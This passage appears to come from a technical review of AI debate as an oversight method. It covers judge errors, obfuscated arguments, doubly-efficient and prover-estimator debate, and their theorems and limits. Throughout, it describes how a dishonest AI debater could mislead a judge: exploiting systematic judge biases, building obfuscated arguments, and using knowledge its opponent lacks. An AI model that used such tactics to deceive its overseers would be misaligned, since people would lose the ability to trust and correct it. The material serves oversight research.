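A judge can also go wrong without any manipulation. Kenton and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 debates on logic questions in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error itself, and the honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. These failures differ from the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which the honest debater cannot identify the flaw.

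The statistics collected during training do not separate these cases, because the judge's MCC falls whether Alice distracts the judge or offers a long derivation whose error Bob cannot find. To tell them apart, researchers would need to show the failed debates to a much stronger judge and give equally able critics more time to look for the flaw. If the stronger judge gets the answer right from the same transcript, the first judge caused the failure. If the new critics are confident that the answer is wrong but cannot find the error, the debate contains something close to an obfuscated argument.

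One DeepMind experiment comes close to this. Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to train Bob while keeping Alice fixed. Bob learned reasonably well to say whether Alice's answer was right when he was rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when he was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. This resembles an honest expert who knows the truth but cannot convince others of it. However, Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts too noisy. They also did not examine in detail what Bob wrote, so he may have found the errors and failed to persuade the judge, or known only that something was wrong.

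### Systematic errors in the judge

Judges make random mistakes too, but these do less damage in training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), an outline of how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, assumes that random errors average out over many debates. Systematic errors do not, because a debater can learn to cause them. If a judge is right 60% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of 101 verdicts is right about 98% of the time. If the judge always falls for a certain kind of appeal, all 101 verdicts will contain the same mistake.

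According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and co-authors showed in 2026 that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that a jury of different judges might reduce the risk. They also consider it crucial to know how a judge performs in the worst case, on the claims that a debater trying to exploit the judge could reach. Average performance on ordinary questions does not reveal this.

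Carro and colleagues tested the jury proposal with model judges. After reading a debate, groups of seven different models discussed it, and their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Groups of seven copies of the same model went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no reliable difference. In groups of identical models, judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority view, and they switched more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

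With human judges, the best method was a vote that gave more weight to confident judges. Its accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterward. The debaters in these tests were not trained against the jury.

A varied jury makes sense as a defence against judge hacking, since an appeal that works on one judge may not work on another. It helps much less against an obfuscated argument. Seven judges can check seven times as many steps as one, but that hardly helps if the argument has a million steps and only one is false. The jury also cannot rely on the honest debater to point out the flaw, because the honest debater cannot find it either.

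### Do short solutions leave room for an obfuscated argument?

Obfuscated arguments can still arise in mathematics problems with known answers. Bob may solve the problem by another route, get a different answer, and still not see where Alice went wrong. DeepMind allows for this in one of its prompts, telling Bob not to endorse a solution in which he finds no error, because he may have missed one, and to direct the judge to the part that most needs checking. Kenton and colleagues do not report how often Bob was in this position.

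There is little room for this, however, because the solutions are short. If Bob is sure that the answer is wrong, he can check a contest solution line by line, and more time or computation will usually reveal the error. Errors are even easier to find in the programs and Lean proofs that Arcadia Alignment used, because a failed test shows that a program is wrong and Lean identifies the line where a proof fails. The researchers also turned off the critic's hidden reasoning to save money, and noticed that the critic often raised several false objections before settling on a real one. By then, the judge had grown suspicious. That critic lacked time to think, whereas an honest debater could think about an obfuscated argument for much longer and still not find the flaw.

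Right and wrong solutions looked alike, as the third condition requires, but the judge, too, could read each solution in full and did not have to take most of it on trust. Apart from an attempt to train prover-estimator debaters, no experiment in this line of research has trained models in debates where the judge sees only one path through a much larger argument.

Using problems with known answers is reasonable, since experimenters need some way to score the debates, but a better test would use ones whose solutions run to thousands of dependent steps. Kenton and colleagues also point out that scoring only the final answer changes the critic's task. In theory, Bob should only need to expose one bad step in Alice's reasoning. Under this scoring, he and the judge may still have to work out the correct answer themselves, because flawed reasoning can end in a right answer.

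In one of their side experiments, they asked Alice, without a critic, to write her solution as numbered steps with a length limit on each, so that the judge could check them in turn. Her accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary baseline and then fell faster. They suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics, but they did not study the transcripts, so nobody knows whether the judge approved a series of plausible steps that led to a false answer. The experiment does show that dividing an argument into small steps is no protection by itself.

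Training gave the debaters a real incentive to deceive, which the earlier experiments had lacked. But Alice could win more easily by solving the problem, and Bob by wearing down the judge, so neither had much reason to discover a tactic as difficult as obfuscation.

Judge hacking also transfers more easily from one question to the next. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, Alice's ability to persuade the judge generalised to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. An obfuscated argument has to use claims from the disputed subject, so a debater must build a new one each time. As long as simpler tricks succeed, the absence of obfuscated arguments from a training run is weak evidence that debate would withstand them. Debaters may also find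 obfuscated arguments more attractive as judges get better at resisting everything else.

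## Protocols with proofs: doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate

Experiments can only test debaters that someone has prompted or trained, while a proof can cover every strategy available to a debater with a given amount of computation, including obfuscated arguments that no model has yet learned to build. Theorists have proved such results for two protocols. In doubly-efficient debate, a debater must write out the whole argument so that the opponent can search it for the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, the debaters leave most of the argument unwritten, and the opponent only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true.

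### Writing the whole argument out

The 2018 theorem assumed that both debaters had unlimited computation. In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the honest debater's computation. Suppose an AI needs T steps to solve a problem without having to justify the result, and a person could judge each step. An honest debater then needs only slightly more computation, on the order of T × log T steps, to win even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The number of human judgments does not depend on T.

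In the basic protocol, Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge decides the debate on that step alone, asking a person if necessary. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post by the same team, gives the example of reviewing research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Some steps depend on human judgment, such as whether a study has clear methodological flaws, and for these Alice predicts what an expert would say. If Bob disputes a prediction, an expert has to look at only that study.

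An obfuscated argument fails here because Bob can read all of it, even if it has a million steps, which is too many for a person. But the protocol requires Alice to be able to write out her reasoning in steps that a person could check, given enough time. The team concedes that the written-out reasoning may be far too long to produce. A model may have learned a shortcut that gives the answer quickly, while the human-checkable justification could be about as long as the model's training data.

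Recursion can reduce how much Alice has to write, but obfuscated arguments can remove that saving. Suppose Alice's own reasoning has 1,000 steps, and justifying each one to a person takes another 1,000. The full argument has a million steps, but if Alice expands only the step that Bob disputes, she writes 2,000. However, Alice can include steps whose truth neither debater knows, and Bob may have to expand them all to find the false one.

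The team considered letting Bob expose such bluffs by asking a similar question whose answer he already knows. If Alice claims that a huge number has no factors in some range, Bob can multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. But for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, it is hard to find even one question together with its answer. A reader also pointed out that the copy could say it does not know.

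*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) reduces the judge's work further. If a circuit of m logic gates can carry out the judge's procedure, the judge needs to read only about log₂ m + 3 bits of the debate, or 23 bits for a million gates. Bob names the gate where he says the calculation goes wrong, and the judge checks that gate. This saves the judge's time but doesn't help Bob win when he cannot find the flaw.

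### The rules of prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate returns to recursion but changes who chooses the branch. In earlier recursive protocols, Bob had to choose the branch that contained the flaw. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, Alice, the prover, chooses it. Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities, and Alice has to show where they are wrong. If Bob suspects that a program is faulty, he can give a low probability that it works without finding the bug, and Alice must supply enough tests to make that estimate unreasonable.

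The team published the protocol in June 2025 and revised it in July 2026. The current rules are as follows:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. A program draws "true" or "false" at random, using Bob's probability. Alice earns a small opening reward if the draw agrees with her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
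4. She splits the claim into a few subclaims. A known rule determines whether the claim is true from the truth of its subclaims. The rule might be that all of them must hold, or that most must.
5. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false among the subclaims.
6. The program checks Bob's consistency by drawing one combination from his probabilities and applying the rule. Alice gains or loses depending on how the result compares with Bob's earlier estimate.
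7. Alice picks one subclaim to continue with. Bob's overall probability for it becomes the estimate for the next round.
8. After a fixed number of splits, a person decides whether the last claim is true, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

For each consistency check, and for the person's verdict at the end, Alice receives

reward = w × s × (v − p)

Here p is Bob's earlier estimate, and v is 1 if the draw comes out "true" or the person answers "true", and 0 otherwise. The sign s is +1 if Alice said the estimate was too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. The stake w grows by a fixed factor each round and reaches 1 at the end. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

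Suppose Bob gives a claim a 20% chance, then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply a 50% chance. Alice gains 0.3 × w on average if she said that 20% was too low, and loses the same amount if she said it was too high. She therefore gains from a consistency check only if Bob contradicts himself in the direction she predicted.

The last claim in the debate concerns a small piece of the underlying proof. A fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the debate must supply that piece, so Alice cannot tailor her evidence to the final dispute. Cross-examination in the physics debates used copies of the debaters for a similar purpose.

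The 2025 rules, as Brown-Cohen and Irving described them, differed in some details. Bob gave his probabilities one subclaim at a time, and each could depend on the truth of the earlier ones. The judge decided whether these probabilities fitted Bob's estimate for the claim above. Alice won or lost that round's stake depending on whether she had predicted the mismatch. Each round multiplied the stake by a "reward ratio" r greater than 2, which made each stake larger than all the earlier ones combined. With a ratio of 3, for example, the stakes are 1, 3, 9 and 27, so winning the last more than makes up for losing the first three, which total 13. In the current version, the growth factor depends on how fragile an argument the protocol has to accept.

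### A worked example

Suppose Alice defends a claim F that both debaters know is false, arguing that A is true and that A implies F. Neither debater has any idea whether A is true. As in the logic example from 2020, exactly one of her two subclaims is false. If A is true, the false one is that A implies F, and otherwise it is that A is true. The debate allows two splits before a person decides. The stakes double each time, from 1/8 for the opening reward to 1/4, 1/2 and 1.

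Bob's estimate for F is 0, so the draw says "false" and Alice gets no opening reward. She says that 0 is too low and presents her two subclaims. Bob responds with these probabilities:

| A | A implies F | Bob's probability |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0 |
| true | false | 1/2 |
| false | true | 1/2 |
| false | false | 0 |

Bob has not said which subclaim is false, and his overall probability for each is 1/2. But Alice's argument needs both to be true, and he gives that a probability of 0. This matches his estimate of 0 for F, so the consistency check gives Alice no reward. Under the 2025 rules, he would have said 1/2 for A and then 0 for "A implies F" assuming A is true, and the product is again 0.

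Alice continues with A, to which Bob has given a probability of 1/2. She supports it with "C implies A" and "(C implies A) implies A", where C is another claim that neither debater knows anything about. If A is true, both subclaims are true, and if A is false, exactly one is false, and C determines which. Bob therefore gives a probability of 1/2 to both being true and 1/4 to each of the two cases in which only one is. Under the 2025 rules, he would have given 3/4 for "C implies A" and 2/3 for the other subclaim if "C implies A" is true. The product is 1/2, which matches his estimate for A.

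Alice now picks "C implies A", which has an overall probability of 3/4 in Bob's table, and a person judges it. If she said 3/4 is too low, she gains 1/4 when the statement is true and loses 3/4 when it is false. The statement is true three times out of four in debates of this kind, so she breaks even on average. If she said 3/4 is too high, the signs reverse and she still breaks even.

| What the round tests | Stake | Alice's reward if she says "too low" | Average |
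|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for F, against A and "A implies F" | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 for A, against its two subclaims | 1/2 | +1/4 or −1/4, equally often | 0 |
| 3/4 for "C implies A", against the person's verdict | 1 | +1/4 three times in four, otherwise −3/4 | 0 |

If Alice had admitted at the start that F was false, she would have received the opening reward of 1/8. By lying, she gives up that reward and gains nothing on average, even though neither debater ever finds the flaw.

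More splits don't help Alice. After 20 splits in ordinary recursion, Bob would almost certainly miss the one false statement. Here, he can give each final statement a probability of just under 100%, and Alice gains less than a millionth for correctly saying that this is too low.

Bob cannot protect himself by doubting everything, either. Suppose he gives A a probability of 0 instead of 1/2, and Alice says this is too low. If he gives realistic probabilities for the subclaims of A, she gains 1/4 on average from the consistency check. If he lowers those probabilities to match his estimate of 0, at least one of them must be 1/4 too low. Alice picks that one and gains 1/4 on average from the person's verdict.

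### Why a dishonest prover gains almost nothing

In the worked example, Bob knew the right odds. In a real debate he has to work them out, and Alice may know something that makes the subclaims she picks more likely to be true than he thinks. The soundness theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantees that Bob has good enough probabilities available at a limited cost. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the factor by which the stakes grow, and d the number of splits. For any strategy that Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that ensures

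Alice's average reward ≤ (share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

The margin η can be arbitrarily small if Bob is allowed more computation. In the worked example, ρ and d are both 2, so ρ^(d+1) is 8. If Alice answers 60% of questions correctly, she can earn at most 0.075 plus the margin, compared with 0.125 plus the margin if she answers all of them correctly.

The proof builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting a guess:

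1. Start by giving every combination of true and false subclaims the same probability.
2. Look for a test, built from Alice's own strategy, that tells Bob's probabilities apart from the true answers on average over many questions. For example, the subclaims that Alice picks might be true 80% of the time while Bob gives them only 60%.
3. Move Bob's probabilities slightly in the direction that removes this difference, and adjust them so that they still add up to 1.
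4. Repeat until no test finds a difference larger than a chosen threshold δ.

This procedure is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method that makes a small correction after each error. Proven limits on the method's average error imply that the corrections must stop after a number of steps at most proportional to 2^q/δ², where q is the number of subclaims in each split. Bob's finished strategy is the initial guess plus these corrections, each of which he can compute by calling Alice's strategy.

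Alice's method for choosing a subclaim and saying how Bob is wrong is one of the tests. If it earned her more than a tiny reward on average, it would detect a difference between Bob's probabilities and the truth, and the corrections would not have stopped. So she can expect little more than the opening reward, which depends on how often her answer to the main question is right.

Nobody could run this procedure in practice, because looking for a test requires the true answers, which take too much computation to find. The proof shows only that Bob has a strategy of limited size. Training would have to find an equally good strategy some other way, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

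### Why an honest prover wins, and where stability enters

Completeness requires that honesty earn Alice a reward whatever Bob does. She always knows whether the current claim is true, so she calls Bob's probability "too low" if the claim is true and "too high" if it is false. She then continues with the subclaim for which Bob's probability is furthest from the truth.

If Bob lies about the main claim, he can still give realistic probabilities for the subclaims, but these contradict his earlier estimate and Alice gains immediately. Or he can lie about the subclaims too, and Alice follows one of these lies into the next round, where the stakes are higher. If he keeps lying until the end, the person's verdict exposes him.

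This only works if Bob cannot divide a large lie into many tiny ones. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 steps, all true, and Bob says the claim is certainly false. He then says exactly one step is false and each is equally likely to be the one. His probabilities are consistent with his estimate for the claim, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. He has given each step a 99% chance of being true, so whichever one she picks, she can expose an error of only 1%.

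Stability limits how much damage such small errors can do. It is the property that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims do not overturn the main claim. In the current version, an argument is ρ-stable if every split in it satisfies the following condition for any error ε:

if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim comes out wrong with probability at most ρ × ε

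The condition must hold even if Bob chooses which subclaims are wrong together. The 100-step argument has a ρ of 100, because a 1% error in every step can completely overturn the conclusion. An argument with nine steps that must all hold has a ρ of 9.

Suppose that a claim is true if most of nine studies support it, and all nine do. The claim fails only if at least five studies are wrong. If Bob says that a random five are wrong, he gives each study a 5/9 chance of being wrong, and the claim fails every time. The argument's ρ is therefore 9/5, or 1.8. A narrower majority raises ρ. If only two-thirds of a large group of studies support a claim, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a ρ of 4.

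The calculation for an honest Alice is short when ρ is 2 and there are two splits. Let e₀ be Bob's error about the main claim, and let e₁ and e₂ be his largest errors about the subclaims in the first and second split. On average, Alice gets at least:

- (1/8) × (1 − e₀) from the opening reward
- (1/4) × (e₀ − 2e₁) from the first consistency check
- (1/2) × (e₁ − 2e₂) from the second consistency check
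- e₂ from the person's verdict

The terms with e₁ and e₂ cancel, leaving a total of 1/8 + e₀/8. Alice earns at least 1/8 whatever Bob does, and more if he lies about the main claim. These terms cancel because the stakes grow at the same rate as errors can grow from subclaims to claims. In general, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1).

Alice must also know the right answer to every subclaim that could come up. Otherwise, it would be too easy to make an argument look stable. Irving noted in the comments on the 2025 post that one could rewrite any problem in an algebraic form that spreads the evidence over a very large number of values. Every such argument would then have plenty of independent support, but Alice might be unable to compute the values she claimed.

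The protocol needs stability only for completeness. A dishonest Alice gains nothing by offering an unstable argument, because the soundness theorem also covers unstable arguments. An honest Alice who has only unstable arguments can lose even when both debaters know she is right. Brown-Cohen et al. accept this as the safer kind of failure. Barnes finds such cases easy to think of but says they may be relatively rare.

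### An error in the 2025 theorem

The original version defined stability using the conditional probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors, found the error and corrected it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead.

The distinction matters because Bob can make his errors coincide. In their 2025 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a stable argument as one in which a 90% belief in each subclaim should give, say, a 95% belief in the main claim. Three studies can achieve this if the main claim needs only two of them to be right and their errors are independent. When each has a 10% chance of being wrong, at least two are wrong only 2.8% of the time. But Bob could say there is a 10% chance that all three are wrong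 and a 90% chance that all three are right. Each study still has a 90% chance of being right, but the main claim is now wrong 10% of the time, as often as any single study.

If Bob may correlate his errors, no argument can guarantee that they shrink, and ρ is at least 1 for any claim that depends on its subclaims. The corrected theorem therefore lets errors grow but limits how fast, and raises the stakes at the same rate. The current definition therefore admits conjunctive arguments, which Barnes understood the 2025 definition to exclude because their errors add up. However, their ρ equals the number of steps in each split, so verifying them takes a lot of resources.

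Barnes called the title "Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" a bit misleading and expected it to change. The 2026 version keeps the title, but its abstract makes the more modest claim that the protocol mitigates the obfuscated-arguments problem under certain stability assumptions.

### What the theorems imply for training

The size of the reward for honesty determines how many debates training needs. With ordinary recursion, Bob finds the single flaw in an obfuscated argument about once in q^d debates, where q is the number of subclaims per split and d is the number of splits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol reduces the number of debates needed for a useful training signal to about ρ^d. With nine subclaims per split and five splits, q^d is 59,049. If each claim requires a majority of its nine subclaims to be true, ρ^d is about 19. If each claim requires all nine, ρ is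 also 9, and the protocol needs about as many debates as ordinary recursion.

Another drawback is the high proven bound on Bob's computation. The bound, measured in calls to Alice's strategy, includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a split, because Bob has to give a probability for every combination of subclaims. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten, so each claim has to be split into only a few subclaims.

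The bound also grows with 1/η², and η must be smaller than the reward for honesty, or a liar might earn as much as an honest prover. For an argument that divides each claim into two parts that must both hold, 20 rounds of splitting would require an η below 1 in 2 million, and 1/η² would exceed 4 trillion. The whole argument has only about a million final statements, so writing it all out would take less computation. Bob may need much less computation than the bound allows, but the theorem guarantees a saving over doubly-efficient debate only when arguments are very stable, with ρ much smaller than q.

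A second theorem combines soundness and completeness. It concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best reply. Alice has to commit first because the soundness proof builds Bob's strategy from hers. If her honest arguments are stable and she knows the answers to their subclaims on nearly all questions, she answers correctly more than 95% of the time at equilibrium.

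"Nearly all" can be demanding. With a ρ of 2 and two splits, the protocol can guarantee 95% only if each requirement fails on at most one question in 800. With 20 splits, the limit is about one in 200 million.

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training, so that she always faces something close to his best reply. Developers could then tell from Alice's average reward whether training had succeeded, without knowing the right answers. If that reward reached the level the theorem guarantees an honest prover, her answers would be mostly right. But the guarantee applies to averages, and a single debate can still reward the wrong side.

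### What the debaters have to know

The theorems treat the person's final verdict as the truth. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader asked what would happen if people had a consistent bias, for example rating pleasant claims as more probable than unpleasant ones. Alice could choose subclaims that trigger the bias. Bob would lose if he disagreed with the person, but if he predicted the biased verdicts, his probabilities might be inconsistent. Irving agreed that systematic errors were a serious problem and hoped other protocols could reduce it.

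The soundness proof also assumes that Bob can use everything Alice knows. His strategy calls hers at every step, so he can use any method she has for telling true subclaims from false ones.

An obfuscated argument meets this assumption as long as neither debater can locate the flaw. But suppose Alice secretly multiplies two large primes and claims that the product is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. For simplicity, suppose that only the range with the smaller prime counts. Bob knows that one range must contain a factor, but not which, so he gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice knows which one is false, so she can pick another, say that 90% is too low, and be right every time. The rules allow this, and she can gain from a false claim because her estimates are better than Bob's.

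When another reader asked about a flaw that Alice could find and Bob could not, Irving answered that the protocol needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows." One way to provide it is to use the same model, or two very similar ones, for both roles and let Bob see Alice's reasoning or everything in her context. Irving thinks Alice should then be unable to hide a flaw. If she is a stronger or very different model, he expects that she can navigate some arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

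## Whether prover-estimator debate meets the objection

When Brown-Cohen and Irving posted a summary of prover-estimator debate in June 2025, Barnes commented that the technical work had impressed her, and that stating the problem precisely enough to prove something meaningful about it was a big accomplishment. But she did not think the paper should much change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments threaten oversight methods that rely on recursion. Irving replied that he agreed.

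### The exchange over completeness

Barnes sees two ways the problem might be manageable. It might rarely come up, because obfuscated arguments are hard to build for most claims or because debaters can usually support what they know with a compact, stable argument. Or someone might design a protocol that detects whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. A judge could then trust even a long and fragile argument, such as a proof in a field that both debaters understand well. Prover-estimator debate does not attempt this. It treats a fragile argument the same way whether or not the debaters could have spotted a bad step at once.

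Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the 2025 safety case sketch, asked Barnes why she did not count the prover-estimator paper as a substantial update. He wondered whether she already knew that obfuscated arguments harm only completeness, in which case he thought the paper should still change the minds of most people who had heard of the problem. He also wondered whether she thought Bob's winning strategy would take too much computation to matter, even though the paper proves that a fairly small one exists. Barnes replied that the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post, and that by obfuscated arguments she had always meant a completeness problem.

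There is a good case for Pfau's view. Before 2025, to be safe from obfuscated arguments, a judge had to reject every long argument or have the debaters write everything out. Prover-estimator debate keeps recursion, gives a dishonest prover almost no reward whatever argument she chooses, and still lets an honest prover win with a long argument if she has one that is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that her other arguments for the same answer may be unstable, but she will lose with those on average, so training should push her towards the stable one. They also think it reasonable to distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many rough human judgments.

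Barnes's case depends on how the protocol handles the remaining arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that it "cannot distinguish between true and false arguments" if both are unstable, so it rejects both. A judge in 2020 could already do that by distrusting any argument that might be obfuscated. The honest arguments in the physics debates were largely conjunctive, which makes them unstable, so the protocol would reject them too.

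Whether prover-estimator debate meets the objection therefore depends heavily on how many true answers have a stable argument, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say that their paper "does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice." Barnes's example of an answer that lacks one comes from Christiano and concerns unsupervised translation. A model can learn to translate between two languages without seeing a text in both. It may then translate a sentence correctly, but the evidence for that translation is spread across all its training text, and no compact argument contains it. Still, Barnes thinks that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

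Pfau agreed that researchers should study how often stable arguments exist, and proposed a way to do it. The debaters see a textbook proof that the judge cannot see, and they debate whether the book uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics will not show which proof is in the book. The honest debater has to argue from a sense of which proof is natural or clear, much as a senior researcher does when advising a junior one. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this case. His example is close to Barnes's mechanics problem, in which an expert prefers one method for reasons the expert cannot explain.

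### How small errors overturn a conjunctive argument

Small doubts compound, as they did in the physics debates. If a true answer rests on 20 independent steps, all of which must hold, and a careful layperson is 97% sure of each, the chance that the whole argument holds is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the layperson would have to be about 99.7% sure of every step.

A dishonest estimator can already mislead by slightly understating the probability of each of many steps, and an imperfect judge removes the penalty for doing so. Suppose that all 20 steps are true, but the judge mistakenly rejects a true step 3% of the time. Bob says there is a 60% chance that exactly one step is false, which gives the conclusion a 40% chance of being true and each step a 97% chance. These numbers are consistent, and the judge also accepts each step 97% of the time, so Alice gains nothing from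 either check. Bob has therefore cut her opening reward by 60% without being penalized.

When a reader asked for an example of a claim without a stable argument, Barnes answered that stability trades off against compactness, and that what matters is how quickly the debaters get evidence of who is lying as they explore the tree. If an argument has 20 steps and one false step is enough to produce a false conclusion, picking a step at random finds the false one 5% of the time. If an argument has a million steps and 1% of them must be false to produce a false conclusion, a random pick finds a false one only 1% of the time, so the short argument is easier to verify even though it is more fragile.

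This makes the physics arguments look less hopeless than the million-statement example from logic. A tree with six levels of two-way splits has 64 final statements. If all of them must hold, ρ is 2 at each split, and the protocol needs about 2⁶ = 64 debates to produce a useful training signal. With 20 levels, it needs about a million. A training run can include 64 debates per question, so the remaining obstacle for the small tree is whether the judge can reliably assess single statements in physics, which the theorem assumes.

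### Majority voting over independent evidence

In the 2025 version of the paper, the authors offered a way to make a fragile argument stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe it as a classical error-correction method due to the mathematician John von Neumann. Alice supports each claim with several independent pieces of evidence, and the claim stands if most of them hold up. With 11 pieces, each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only if at least six pieces are wrong together:

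P(majority wrong) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11, which is about 0.0003

C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k pieces out of 11. If Alice can support each of the 20 steps in this way, the chance that all of them hold rises from 54% to 99.4%, even though each piece of evidence is less reliable than an original step. She needs 220 pieces of evidence instead of 20 steps, which is a modest amount of extra work.

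The benefit depends on the pieces going wrong independently. Suppose they share a hidden weakness, such as a biased measuring instrument or a mistaken assumption that every source has copied, and this sometimes makes them all wrong at once. The rest of the time, they go wrong independently. The table shows how often the majority fails if each piece, on its own, is still wrong 10% of the time.

| Pieces of evidence | No shared weakness | All wrong together 1% of the time | All wrong together 5% of the time | All errors shared |
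|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10% |

More evidence removes independent errors but not shared ones. A shared weakness that affects only one case in a hundred makes the vote over 11 pieces of evidence fail more than 30 times as often. If the pieces behind each of the 20 steps share all their errors, but different steps go wrong independently, the whole argument holds only 12% of the time. The plain conjunctive argument holds much more often because its steps are more reliable.

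A judge who checks the pieces one at a time cannot tell the columns of the table apart, because the error rate for a single piece is the same in all of them. The columns differ only in which pieces fail together. To detect this, the judge would need many past cases with known answers, or a good guess about the common cause. An unreviewed forum post from 2026, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, makes the same point and quotes the 2025 paper's admission that independence "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles," where the oracles are that paper's formal stand-in for human judgment. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person who receives three pieces of evidence could accurately say if they are independent, and they list finding independent evidence in practice as an open problem.

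A majority vote over 11 pieces can fail more often than it would if all the errors overlapped completely. The vote fails once six pieces are wrong, so the most damaging pattern is for exactly six to fail together, a different six each time. Each piece can then be wrong 10% of the time while the majority is wrong about 18% of the time. The corrected definition of stability already allows for this, because it gives this vote a ρ of 11/6, and 11/6 × 10% is about 18%. The 2026 theorem therefore no longer requires independent errors, and the current version of the paper has dropped the majority-vote construction from its main text.

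Weaknesses shared by many studies still matter outside the theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of deciding whether most of the scientific literature supports a drug's efficacy. If two-thirds of the studies do, the answer is stable however the errors are distributed. But a patient wants to know whether the drug works, and if most of the studies used the same misleading measure of recovery, the literature can support a drug that doesn't. To catch this, either the judge has to notice the bad measure when examining a single study, or someone has to question the agreed rule that a majority of studies settles the matter, and the protocol's rewards don't prompt either.

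Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the important questions fall into two groups. The answers to some depend on every step of an argument being exactly right, as in a mathematical proof, and debaters could write those arguments in Lean for a computer to check. The answers to others, as in empirical science, rest on many noisy pieces of evidence, and prover-estimator debate could handle those. The physics debates fit neither group well. Their reasoning depended on every step, as a proof does, but much of it consisted of deciding which principle applied to a particular iceberg or water pipe, and Lean cannot check that decision until someone has turned the physical situation into formulas. The same holds for many arguments about how a complicated program will behave or a legal contract will apply in a new situation. Nobody has counted how many important questions are like this.

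### A limit on every protocol of this kind

Li and colleagues show how far better rules can go towards letting the judge accept fragile honest arguments too. They designed a second protocol for the same class of problems, in which Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then show that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, so he never has to know which subclaim is false.

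Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice has misdescribed at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, his chance of picking a misdescribed paper is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%. If Alice instead says that only 50 papers support the claim, one misdescribed paper is enough to make it false, and Bob's chance may be as low as 2%.

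For an argument of any shape, Bob finds his probabilities by giving each subclaim a weight. He makes the overall total as small as possible while ensuring that every group of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This smallest overall total is ρ, which complexity theorists call the fractional block sensitivity. If Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, he picks a false one with a probability of at least 1/ρ. In the example with 66 papers, any 17 of them can overturn the claim, so a weight of 1/17 each is enough, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. In a conjunctive argument, every step needs a weight of 1, so ρ equals the number of steps.

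After d splits, Bob catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. This protocol has two advantages over prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee holds for each question instead of on average over many, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob therefore does not have to adapt to Alice's particular way of lying, so Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable.

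They also prove that no protocol can do much better if verdicts are its only source of information about human judgment. Even if Bob and the judge work together honestly and can see the whole argument, they need at least (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ verdicts to reach the right answer with an error rate of ε, as long as the final statements are all different. For a conjunctive argument with 20 two-way splits and an error rate of 5%, that is about 944,000 verdicts out of 1,048,576 final statements. Bob might supply most of these himself by predicting what a person would say, but the debaters would then be doing nearly all the work of writing out the argument.

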